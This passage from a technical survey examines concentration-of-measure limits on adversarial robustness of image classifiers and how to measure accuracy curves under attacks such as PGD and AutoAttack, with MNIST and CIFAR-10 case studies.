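For the standard Gaussian, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a coordinate axis attains the limit in every norm. With a clean error of 5% and ε = 1, the smallest possible adversarial error (one minus adversarial accuracy) is 25.95% in any dimension. Prescott and colleagues drew 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions and searched for half-spaces that expand as little as possible in ℓ∞. They found one that contained 5.20% of the test samples and whose expansion by 1 contained 26.37%. When they required the half-space to contain half of the samples,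 its expansion contained 84.18%, close to the theoretical minimum of 84.13%. If the corollary were true, both expansions would have contained practically every sample.

When pixels are correlated, a sharper limit for ℓ∞ follows from almost the same argument. Write the class as Σ^(1/2) applied to a standard Gaussian vector Z. If Z moves by an ℓ2 distance of η, a pixel with standard deviation s moves by at most sη. The whole image therefore moves by at most s_max·η in ℓ∞, where s_max is the standard deviation of the most variable pixel. The ordinary Gaussian inequality for Z then gives

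ℓ∞ accuracy at ε ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − err) − ε/s_max),

and a classifier that reads only the most variable pixel attains this limit. The noise level that matters in ℓ∞ is thus the largest standard deviation of any one pixel, not the largest in any direction as in ℓ2. Adding more pixels does not lower the ℓ∞ limit as long as the clean error stays the same.

These two noise levels can differ greatly. Suppose each of 784 pixels has standard deviation 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5. The direction in which all pixels brighten together has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5 × 783) ≈ 19.8, which is the ℓ2 noise level. Prescott and colleagues' factor for ℓ∞ is also 19.8, but s_max is 1. The best half-accuracy size at 5% clean error is therefore 32.6 in ℓ2 and 1.645 in ℓ∞. The ratio is close to √d because the correlation between pixels raises the ℓ2 limit without changing the ℓ∞ limit, so here the corollary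 is nearly right for every classifier.

The correct bound is weak at commonly tested ℓ∞ perturbation sizes. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. If the most variable pixel of a Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the clean error is 2%, adversarial accuracy can still be as high as 96% at ε = 0.1 and 90% at ε = 0.3. Real digits are not Gaussian, but a network that misclassifies most of them at ε = 0.1 makes far more errors than this kind of concentration would require.

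### The cube and the sphere

The same conclusion holds for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, which lie in the unit cube. Shafahi and colleagues remark that their bound for the cube is oddly weak in ℓ∞, because the formula is the same as in ℓ2 even though ℓ∞ perturbations are only interesting below 1, while two images can be as far as √d apart in ℓ2. They conclude that the bound is nevertheless "actually quite tight", because some sets expand in ℓ∞ almost as slowly as it allows.

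One such set is the half of the cube in which the first pixel is at most 0.5. Expanding this set by ε in the ℓ∞ norm leaves a fraction 0.5 − ε of the cube outside it, in any dimension. The bound on this fraction is 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε).

| ε in ℓ∞ | Exact share left outside | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.401 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.308 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.226 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.158 |

Shafahi and colleagues show that the bound tightens if the classifier assigns the class only a small share f of the cube, because one can then add Φ⁻¹(1 − f) inside Φ. The ImageNet photograph dataset has 1,000 classes, so at least one of them has f ≤ 0.001. If that class were spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, its accuracy would be at most 42% at ε = 0.1 and 16% at ε = 0.2. This is a nontrivial ℓ∞ limit at small perturbations, and it comes from the number of classes rather than the input dimension.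 The limit soon becomes trivial for more concentrated classes, whose peak density U is far above 1,000.

For the uniform cube, with σ = 0.40 and a clean error of 2%, the corollary gives an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.04 for 784 pixels. The accuracy of one of Bosman and colleagues' MNIST networks had fallen to about half at that perturbation size. This agreement is not evidence for the corollary, because digits are nothing like uniform noise and the corollary is wrong even for uniform noise. A classifier that errs only when the first pixel exceeds 0.98 also has a 2% clean error, but it still gets 90% right at 0.08, where the corollary would allow 2%.

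The bound for the unit sphere becomes much stronger as d grows, and it also holds in ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ distance between two points is never more than the distance along the surface. But it becomes stronger largely because of scale, since the noise level and a typical coordinate both shrink like 1/√d. If the sphere has radius √d instead, both are about 1 in every high dimension. Thresholds can be meaningfully compared across dimensions only if the pixels keep the same scale, which matters for experiments with enlarged MNIST images.

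### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

Although the factor 1/√d is not universal, many classifiers do have it. Linear classifiers show when. Suppose that a classifier computes the score w·x + b and is correct when the score is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε does best to move every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. For a general norm, Prescott and colleagues prove that the ℓq distance from a correctly labelled input to the error set is

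(w·x + b)/‖w‖r, where 1/q + 1/r = 1.

The norm ‖w‖r, called the dual norm, is the ℓ1 norm of the weights for ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 attacks.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so one can assume ‖w‖₂ = 1. If the class is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the half-accuracy size in ℓq is then σΦ⁻¹(1 − err)/‖w‖r. When k weights have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, the ℓ1 norm of w is √k. Its minimum is 1, at k = 1, and its maximum is √d, at k = d. (Prescott and colleagues give the same range in their appendix, but print ℓ∞ where they mean ℓ1.) The half-accuracy sizes for d = 784, σ = 1 and a clean error of 5% are as follows.

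| Pixels with equal weight | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 6.58 | 1.64 | 0.41 |
| 196 | 23.0 | 1.64 | 0.12 |
| 784 | 46.1 | 1.64 | 0.059 |

All four classifiers have the same clean error and the same ℓ2 curve, but their half-accuracy sizes in ℓ∞ differ by a factor of up to 28. The corollary correctly describes the classifier in the last row. That classifier also shows that the factor √d in the ℓ1 threshold is necessary, since it withstands ℓ1 perturbations 28 times as large as its ℓ2 limit. The weights need not be exactly equal for the factor to be large in ℓ∞. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80√d, or 22.3, and the half-accuracy size is 0.074.

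### The averaging classifier

The best-known example with spread-out weights comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), and Dohmatob uses it to motivate the theory. The two classes, Y = +1 and Y = −1, are equally likely. The first feature of an input equals Y with probability 70% and −Y otherwise. Each of the other d − 1 features is Gaussian with mean ηY and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One of these Gaussian features is almost useless for predicting the class, but together they can predict it almost perfectly.

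The averaging classifier ignores the first feature and takes the sign of the mean of the others. For Y = +1, this mean is Gaussian with mean η and standard deviation 1/√(d − 1), so the clean accuracy is Φ(η√(d − 1)). It is 84% if η = 1/√(d − 1), 95% if η is 1.645 times as large, and 99% if η is 2.33 times as large. For an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the best strategy is to shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class. The mean then shifts by exactly ε, and

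adversarial accuracy at ε = Φ((η − ε)√(d − 1)).

With d = 784 and a clean accuracy of 95%, η is 0.059. Accuracy falls to 50% at ε = η and to 5% at ε = 2η = 0.118. The attack changes each feature by only about a tenth of its standard deviation, but all 783 changes shift the mean in the same direction, while the random variation in the features mostly cancels.

On the same data, a classifier that returns the first feature is right only 70% of the time, but it keeps that accuracy for every ε below 1, regardless of d. An attacker has to move the feature from ±1 to 0 before its sign becomes ambiguous. The corollary does not apply to this feature, because a distribution on two isolated values does not satisfy T2. The classifier therefore fails at a perturbation size near 1/√d or near 1, depending on which features it uses.

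Dohmatob also trained a neural network on simulated data in which every feature is weak, and reports a phase transition "as predicted by our theorems". The most accurate classifier for such data weights all features equally, and the factor 1/√d is correct for that classifier. A network that has learned the task well should come close to it, so the experiment does not test whether the factor applies to other classifiers or data.

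For the averaging classifier, dimension also has separate effects on where accuracy falls and how sharply it falls. The half-accuracy size is η, and the transition width is 2.56/√(d − 1). In the example above, η shrinks with d because the clean error is fixed at 5%. At d = 784 the width is 0.092, which is larger than the half-accuracy size, so the decline is gradual. Suppose instead that η stays at 0.5 as features are added. The clean error then becomes vanishingly small, and the width falls to 0.092 at d = 784 and 0.026 at d = 10,000. Accuracy stays close to 100% until ε is nearly 0.5 and then drops to almost zero. The corollary's threshold, which is 0.51 at d = 784, does not shrink towards zero in this case either, because the clean error falls so fast that log(1/err) grows almost in proportion to d. A threshold that shrinks like 1/√d therefore requires spread-out weights and a clean error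 that stays roughly constant as the dimension increases.

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower a linear classifier's score on each input by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training penalises a large ℓ1 norm and favours classifiers that concentrate their weights on fewer, stronger pixels. An adversarially trained network may therefore be further from the corollary's prediction than a conventionally trained one.

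A neural network's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The gradient of the margin gives a rough check on the factor 1/√d for converting ℓ2 distances to ℓ∞ distances. Close to the input, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier with this gradient as its weights, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm divided by its ℓ2 norm estimates the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance to an error. On MNIST, this ratio lies between 1 and 28, and a value near 28 means that the factor 1/√d is about right for that input. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes on the way to the decision boundary, so measuring the accuracy curve separately in each norm is more reliable than converting one curve into the other.

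## Measuring the accuracy curve of a trained network

The exact distances from test images to the error set usually take too much computation to find. Attacks give upper bounds on these distances and verifiers give lower bounds, so together they bracket the true accuracy curve.

### Setting up the measurement

Measuring the curve requires choosing a norm and a pixel range. A curve measured in one norm gives only bounds on the curve in another. All perturbation sizes below assume brightness values from 0 to 1. Many networks rescale their inputs, for example to the range from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so a change of 8/255 after rescaling is a change of 4/255 to the original image. The attack must also keep every altered pixel inside the permitted range.

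The measurement should include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, with a distance of zero. Some studies leave these images out, so their accuracy curves start at 100%. They then have to report the clean error separately, because the concentration bounds depend on it.

To bracket the fall in accuracy, the grid of perturbation sizes must start at ε = 0 and, as Carlini and colleagues advise, should extend until accuracy reaches 0%. Finding the fall takes little computation if a first pass attacks a thousand images at sizes that double from 1/255 to 128/255, and then at 1. A second pass can use the whole test set and ten or more evenly spaced sizes between the last one with accuracy above 90% and the first one below 10%. If the entire fall lies between two neighbouring grid points, their spacing is only an upper limit on the transition width.

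With n test images and a measured accuracy a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 50% accuracy, a 95% error bar is about ±1 percentage point for 10,000 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±10 for 100. The curve is one minus a cumulative distribution, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% band for the whole curve of ±1.4 points for 10,000 images and ±4.3 for 1,000. These figures account only for the random choice of test images. Measuring the variation between training runs requires training several networks from different random starts, and no error bar accounts for an attack that fails.

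### Attacks at a fixed size

Most attacks use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by exactly ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with two classes. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step often misses errors that several small steps would find.

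Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those small steps:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size η. In ℓ∞, this changes each pixel by η according to the sign of the gradient. In ℓ2, it moves the image a distance η along the gradient.
4. If the result is outside the permitted region, replace it with the nearest point inside. In ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
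5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starts. The attack succeeds if it finds a wrongly labelled image.

The step size has to grow with ε. Forty steps of 0.001 from the original image can change a pixel by at most 0.04, so the measured curve would be flat beyond ε = 0.04 for any network.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.

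The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. If p rounds to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

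which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. They compared attacks on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The most effective fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with DLR left 48.53%.

AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of Auto-PGD: one uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of DLR that tries nine wrong labels, one at a time. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that bring the image closer to misclassification, for up to 5,000 tries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower accuracy than the original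 paper had reported for all but two classifiers, and for 13 the reduction was more than 10%.

A further test is to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy has levelled off, the attack may still be too weak, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often settles at a loss well below what Auto-PGD reaches.

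### Searching for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that alters its predicted label. Attacks like FAB treat the network as linear near the current image, which gives a flat approximation to the decision boundary. They move to the nearest point on this approximation in the chosen norm, recompute the approximation there, and repeat. Once the label changes, they record the distance from the original image and move back towards it to search for a closer error.

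One run per image then gives the whole curve without a grid of ε values. Accuracy at ε is the share of images whose recorded distance exceeds ε, and the median distance is the half-accuracy size, provided that misclassified images are assigned a distance of zero. A fixed-size attack can also find these distances through a binary search over ε for each image, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. Ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1 locate the distance to within 0.001. The search works only if success at one size implies success at every larger size, which is true of an ideal attack but not always of one that misses some adversarial examples.

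The measured curve can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15 for its own attack and 3.24 for the widely used Carlini-Wagner attack, so the network's apparent half-accuracy size differs by a factor of 2.8. The result of comparing the larger value with a theoretical threshold would therefore depend on the attack as much as on the theory.

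AutoAttack remains the usual standard in 2026, mainly through RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. But the ranking uses a single ε per norm, which is little help in finding a threshold. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when ε changed. They build whole curves from groups of minimum-norm attacks, keeping the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image. In tests on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, their ℓ2 group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12, with a budget of 4,000 forward and backward passes through the network compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, the best result was 10 of 13.

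Scionis and colleagues compare attacks using a score from AttackBench, a project described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The score is based on the area under the measured curve, which equals the average distance to the errors the attack finds, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the curve from the whole pool of attacks. A high score is reassuring only if the pool is good, since all the attacks in it may miss the same errors.

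### Certified accuracy

Even a strong attack can miss an error within ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a handwritten eight and an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts found no error, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

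Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof shows that no perturbation of size at most ε causes a misclassification. It is never higher than the true adversarial accuracy at ε. The simplest proof method for ℓ∞ perturbations, interval bound propagation, starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, the vector of interval midpoints m becomes Wm + b, and the vector of half-widths r becomes |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. The image is certified if the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score.

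Interval arithmetic is fast, but it often gives bounds that are too loose because it ignores relations between units. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between −ε and ε, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives the range from −2ε to 2ε. This looseness can build up over many layers, so the certified accuracy may be low even when the network is robust.

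Exact verifiers avoid this slack. A ReLU unit outputs either its input (on) or zero (off), and a network of these units is linear once every unit's state is fixed. A mixed-integer solver searches the combinations of states and excludes whole groups at a time. Gowal and colleagues allowed the solver ten minutes per image, then tried a simpler proof, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. They obtained the following brackets for an MNIST network trained with interval bounds.

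| ε in ℓ∞ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.34% | 98.34% |
| 0.2 | 95.52% | 96.10% |
| 0.3 | 91.95% | 93.88% |
| 0.4 | 85.12% | 89.66% |

The true accuracy lies between the two columns, and the gap between them widens from 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points as ε grows. Such a small gap is possible because the network was small and was trained in a way that made its robustness easier to prove. For large networks with ordinary training, the certified accuracy may drop to zero at a much smaller ε than the measured accuracy, which leaves only the measured accuracy as a useful (upper) bound.

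### Limits that every curve must obey

The true accuracy curve never rises as ε grows, and on a fixed set of images this holds with no allowance for sampling error. If an attack succeeds on even one image at ε = 0.1 but fails on it at 0.2, it has missed an adversarial example at 0.2. The final curve should count an image as lost at every ε above the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. This correction removes any rises that would reveal missed examples, so it is best to look at the uncorrected curve first.

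The grey-image limit also applies to the curve, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of the largest class at ℓ∞ sizes of 0.5 or more. The largest class in the MNIST test set is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the limit is 11.35%. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally large, it is 10%. At an ℓ∞ size of 1, accuracy must be zero unless the network gives every possible image the same label.

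The grey image can be as far as 14 from an MNIST digit in ℓ2 distance. An all-black image allows a check at smaller ε, because digits consist mostly of black pixels and a typical one has an ℓ2 length of about 9. At any ε, all digits with an ℓ2 length below ε must be vulnerable, except those in the class that the network assigns to the black image.

The network in the table above has a certified accuracy of at least 85.12% at ε = 0.4, and the grey-image limit means its true accuracy is at most 11.35% at ε = 0.5. Its accuracy therefore provably falls by at least 73 percentage points over an interval of 0.1. This fall follows from the limited pixel range and does not require concentration of measure, so a sharp fall near an ℓ∞ size of 0.5 is poor evidence for the concentration theory.

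Two more checks compare attacks to detect gradient masking, a failure of gradient-based attacks that makes a network look more robust than it is. One sign of masking is that a cruder attack, such as Square Attack or a set of altered images made for a different network, lowers accuracy further. Another is a measured ℓ2 accuracy at √d·ε that exceeds the measured ℓ∞ accuracy at ε, which is impossible for the true accuracies.

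### A ballot reader whose accuracy rises

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with Auto-PGD, first using the cross-entropy loss and then a margin loss, defined as the highest wrong score minus the correct score. The DLR loss needs a third score, which a two-class network does not have. The table shows the measured accuracy of two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, which have different designs and were trained on different sets of ballot images.

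| ε in ℓ∞ | VGG-16, cross-entropy | VGG-16, margin | ResNet-20, cross-entropy | ResNet-20, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 49.2% | 49.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The VGG-16 curve in the second column rises from 0% to 45.3%, but true adversarial accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation grows. The ResNet-20 curve under cross-entropy never rises, but it fails the other two checks. With equal numbers of filled and empty bubbles, accuracy can be at most 50% from 128/255 onwards, because every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, and it must be zero at 255/255.

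Neither network had any defence against attacks. Mahmood and colleagues traced the attack's failure to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. For one image of a mark, the ResNet-20 scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong label should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero, so the gradient vanished too. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. The rise at 255/255 may come from Auto-PGD's large first step, which can move an image into a region where the network is too confident for the attack to continue.

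A curve that pools the classes can be misleading even when it is correct. For a smaller network in the same study, accuracy under the margin loss was exactly 50% at 16/255 and zero at 32/255. At 16/255, the network misclassified every empty bubble as a mark but still classified every mark correctly. The pooled curve therefore combines two separate falls, one per class. Dohmatob's theorem applies to each class separately, so it should be compared with the curve for each class.

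### A grid that starts too late

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues attacked seven networks on four sets of medical images at ℓ∞ sizes from 2/255 to 32/255. For convolutional networks attacked with their own gradients, the average share of misclassified images stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% over the whole range. For vision transformers, it was at least 99.5%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size.

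An accuracy curve also looks almost level if accuracy has already fallen to near its minimum at the smallest perturbation tested. The CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues attacked went from 40% accuracy at 1/255 to 1% at 4/255, so measurements starting at 4/255 would have shown an almost level curve. The networks that Curl and colleagues tested may instead have mislabelled most of the images before any attack, because their weights were trained on ImageNet photographs and not retrained on medical images. Measuring accuracy at ε = 0 would distinguish between the two explanations. If clean accuracy were high, measurements at a few sizes below 2/255 would locate the fall.

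### Reinforcement-trained networks under PGD

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. Under ℓ2 PGD with 250 steps at ε = 7.0, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy, while the same design with ordinary training fell to 5.00%. The reinforcement-trained network's accuracy falls most steeply at the start, from 88.50% on clean images to 74.98% at ε = 0.25, and then drops only about 19 more points by ε = 7.0.

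The comparison between norms shows that this curve is wrong. Zou and colleagues also ran ℓ∞ PGD on both kinds of network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and one of 16/255 has a length of at most 3.48. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 2.0 or 3.5 could therefore have used those same changes. The ℓ∞ results set upper limits on the ℓ2 curve:

| ε in ℓ2 | Ordinary, ℓ2 PGD | Ordinary, limit from ℓ∞ | Reinforcement, ℓ2 PGD | Reinforcement, limit from ℓ∞ |
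|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25.37% | 47.93% | 70.11% | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 17.59% | 13.35% | 69.05% | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 14.26% | 0.29% | 65.52% | 4.18% |
| 7.0 | 5.00% | 0.29% | 55.77% | 4.18% |

At ε = 7.0, the true accuracy of the reinforcement-trained network is at most 4.18%, not 55.77%. The ordinary network's ℓ2 curve is also too high from ε = 2.0 onwards, so the attack accounts for at least part of its long tail.

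Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Altered images made for the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29% at the same ℓ2 size. Under Square Attack, the two networks' accuracies were 11.6% and 11.96%. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement training hides errors from gradient-based attacks without removing them. They also measured how closely the gradient directions of successive PGD steps matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and as low as −0.2 for the reinforcement-trained one, so its successive steps partly cancelled.

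Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a gain that is harder to attribute to gradient masking. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the combination kept 32.41% accuracy, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Its 48.63% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at ε = 7.0 is still far too high, because ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255 had already reduced the same kind of network to 8.49%.

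## What the MNIST experiments found

Dohmatob tested the theorem's ℓ∞ corollary on simulated data and on MNIST digits. In both cases, accuracy declined slowly as the perturbation size ε grew, then fell fast. Dohmatob interprets this as the predicted phase transition. Later measurements on other MNIST networks show a similar pattern, but the fast drop occurs at very different values of ε depending on how the network was trained.

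### Dohmatob's two experiments

The simulated task has two equally likely classes. Every feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is η for one class and −η for the other. The classifier is a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units. Dohmatob reports that adversarial accuracy decays exponentially beyond the corollary's threshold, ε₀/√d, and is below the clean error once ε reaches twice that threshold.

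This set-up is hard to reconstruct. The input dimension is 1,000 in the text but 10,000 in the figure caption, which changes the predicted threshold by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for the same clean error. The caption also sets η = 1. Taken literally, this makes the task so easy that the best classifier errs on about one input in 10²¹⁹, even with only 1,000 features. No test set would contain such an error, so the measured clean error would be zero and the predicted threshold infinite.

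Perhaps η in the caption is meant to be 1/√d, the order of magnitude the paper uses elsewhere. With 1,000 features, the best classifier then has a clean error of 16%. Its accuracy falls to 50% at ε = 0.032 and to 18% at the predicted threshold of 0.061, so most of the fall comes before the threshold. Its accuracy drops below its clean error at ε = 0.063, about half the size at which the theorem requires this. A network that has learned the task well would therefore pass Dohmatob's second check easily, whether or not the trend in its accuracy changes at the threshold.

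Dohmatob trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, to 98% accuracy on held-out digits. As the perturbation size of the ℓ∞ attacks increased, accuracy fell slowly until what the paper calls a phase-transition point, then exponentially fast to chance level. Dohmatob concludes that the theorem may apply to far more data than the proofs cover, but says a more extensive experimental study would be needed to strengthen the observation.

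The paper does not name the attack. This matters most at the end of the curve, because a weak attack could make accuracy level off near 10%, the chance level. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a conventionally trained MNIST network with single-step FGSM at ε = 0.3 and measured 6.4% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues measured 0.37% on another such network, using 200-step PGD at the same ε.

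The paper does not estimate σ for the digits, so the theory is compatible with a fall in accuracy at almost any perturbation size. With a clean error of 2%, the corollary puts the threshold at 0.10σ, so the predicted fall would start at 0.05 if σ = 0.5 and at 0.15 if σ = 1.5. A fitted decay rate would have helped test the theory, because the bound ties both the threshold and the decay rate to the same σ. If the two had given very different estimates of σ for one curve, that would have been evidence against the theory. The paper reports no such fit. It also reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the curve varies from one network to the next.

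### A well-documented curve for a standard network

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, supply most of the missing details for a similar network. They trained a convolutional network to 99.48% accuracy on MNIST and attacked it with AutoAttack at a range of perturbation sizes. They did the same for networks defended by either ordinary adversarial training, with 40 PGD steps per update, or their own less computationally intensive method, which penalises strong responses along certain sensitive directions and needs no search for adversarial examples.

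| ε in ℓ∞ | Standard training | Sensitivity penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.46% |
| 0.025 | 97.22% | 98.50% | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 90.32% | 95.46% | 97.44% |
| 0.075 | 66.56% | 87.55% | 94.91% |
| 0.1 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 88.67% |
| 0.125 | 2.52% | 40.73% | 74.61% |
| 0.15 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 47.76% |

The standard network's accuracy curve has the shape that Dohmatob describes, except that it ends at zero instead of chance. Accuracy falls by 9 percentage points up to ε = 0.05 and by another 88 by ε = 0.125. Linear interpolation between the rows gives a half-accuracy size of 0.085 for the standard network, 0.117 for the network with the penalty and 0.148 for the adversarially trained network.

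The defended networks were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, so the table shows how well their protection carries over to ℓ∞. Johnson and Rim express ℓ2 sizes as a fraction of the image's length, which averages about 9.2. The standard network's ℓ2 half-accuracy size is 0.12 on this scale, or about 1.1 in absolute terms. At 0.15, or about 1.4, the standard network's accuracy is 17.54% and the adversarially trained network's is 76.03%.

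Even for the standard network, the measured accuracy depends on the attack. At a relative ℓ2 size of 0.1, 20 runs of PGD with 1,000 steps each fooled the network on 9.79% of the digits, while AutoAttack fooled it on 28.01%. With PGD alone, accuracy would have seemed to be still declining slowly at this size, although it had already fallen by more than a quarter.

### A network trained at ε = 0.3

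The best-known robust MNIST network comes from Mądry and colleagues. It has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For each training image, they use PGD to search for the change of ℓ∞ size at most 0.3 that raises the loss most, then adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. PGD takes 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random start.

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 98.8% of clean digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy is 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues also varied ε and noted "a sharp drop shortly after" the perturbation size used in training.

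Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured where this drop occurs. They ran many attacks on the published network and recorded the size of the smallest successful change to each digit, or zero if the network already misclassified it. Accuracy was 88% at ε = 0.3 and 50% at ε = 0.34. It therefore fell about 11 percentage points between 0 and 0.3, and another 38 between 0.3 and 0.34. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) likewise reports that the network is robust up to 0.3 and breaks down above 0.4.

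The fall occurs just past the training size, which matches the bend that Risse and colleagues found at about 0.1 in a network trained at 0.1. A conventionally trained network in the same comparison had a half-accuracy size of 0.08, so adversarial training increased this size about fourfold.

Network size also affects the accuracy curve. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD at ε = 0.3, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of that size classified the digits well after ordinary training. The accuracy of such a network stays near 10% at every perturbation size, so its curve has no threshold.

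A much simpler change, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, has almost the same effect on the half-accuracy size. Schott and colleagues did this before passing the image to an otherwise ordinary convolutional network. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can flip only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. The half-accuracy size of this network is also 0.34, although it already misclassifies more than a third of the digits at 0.3.

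Rounding gives no protection in ℓ2, where the half-accuracy size was 1.1 for the ordinary network and 0.9 for the rounded one. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, and a change of length 0.9 is enough to bring three black pixels to the rounding point of 0.5. The adversarially trained network is also vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. If each pixel can change by any amount, altering four is enough to fool this network on half of the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

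### The disputed ℓ2 curve

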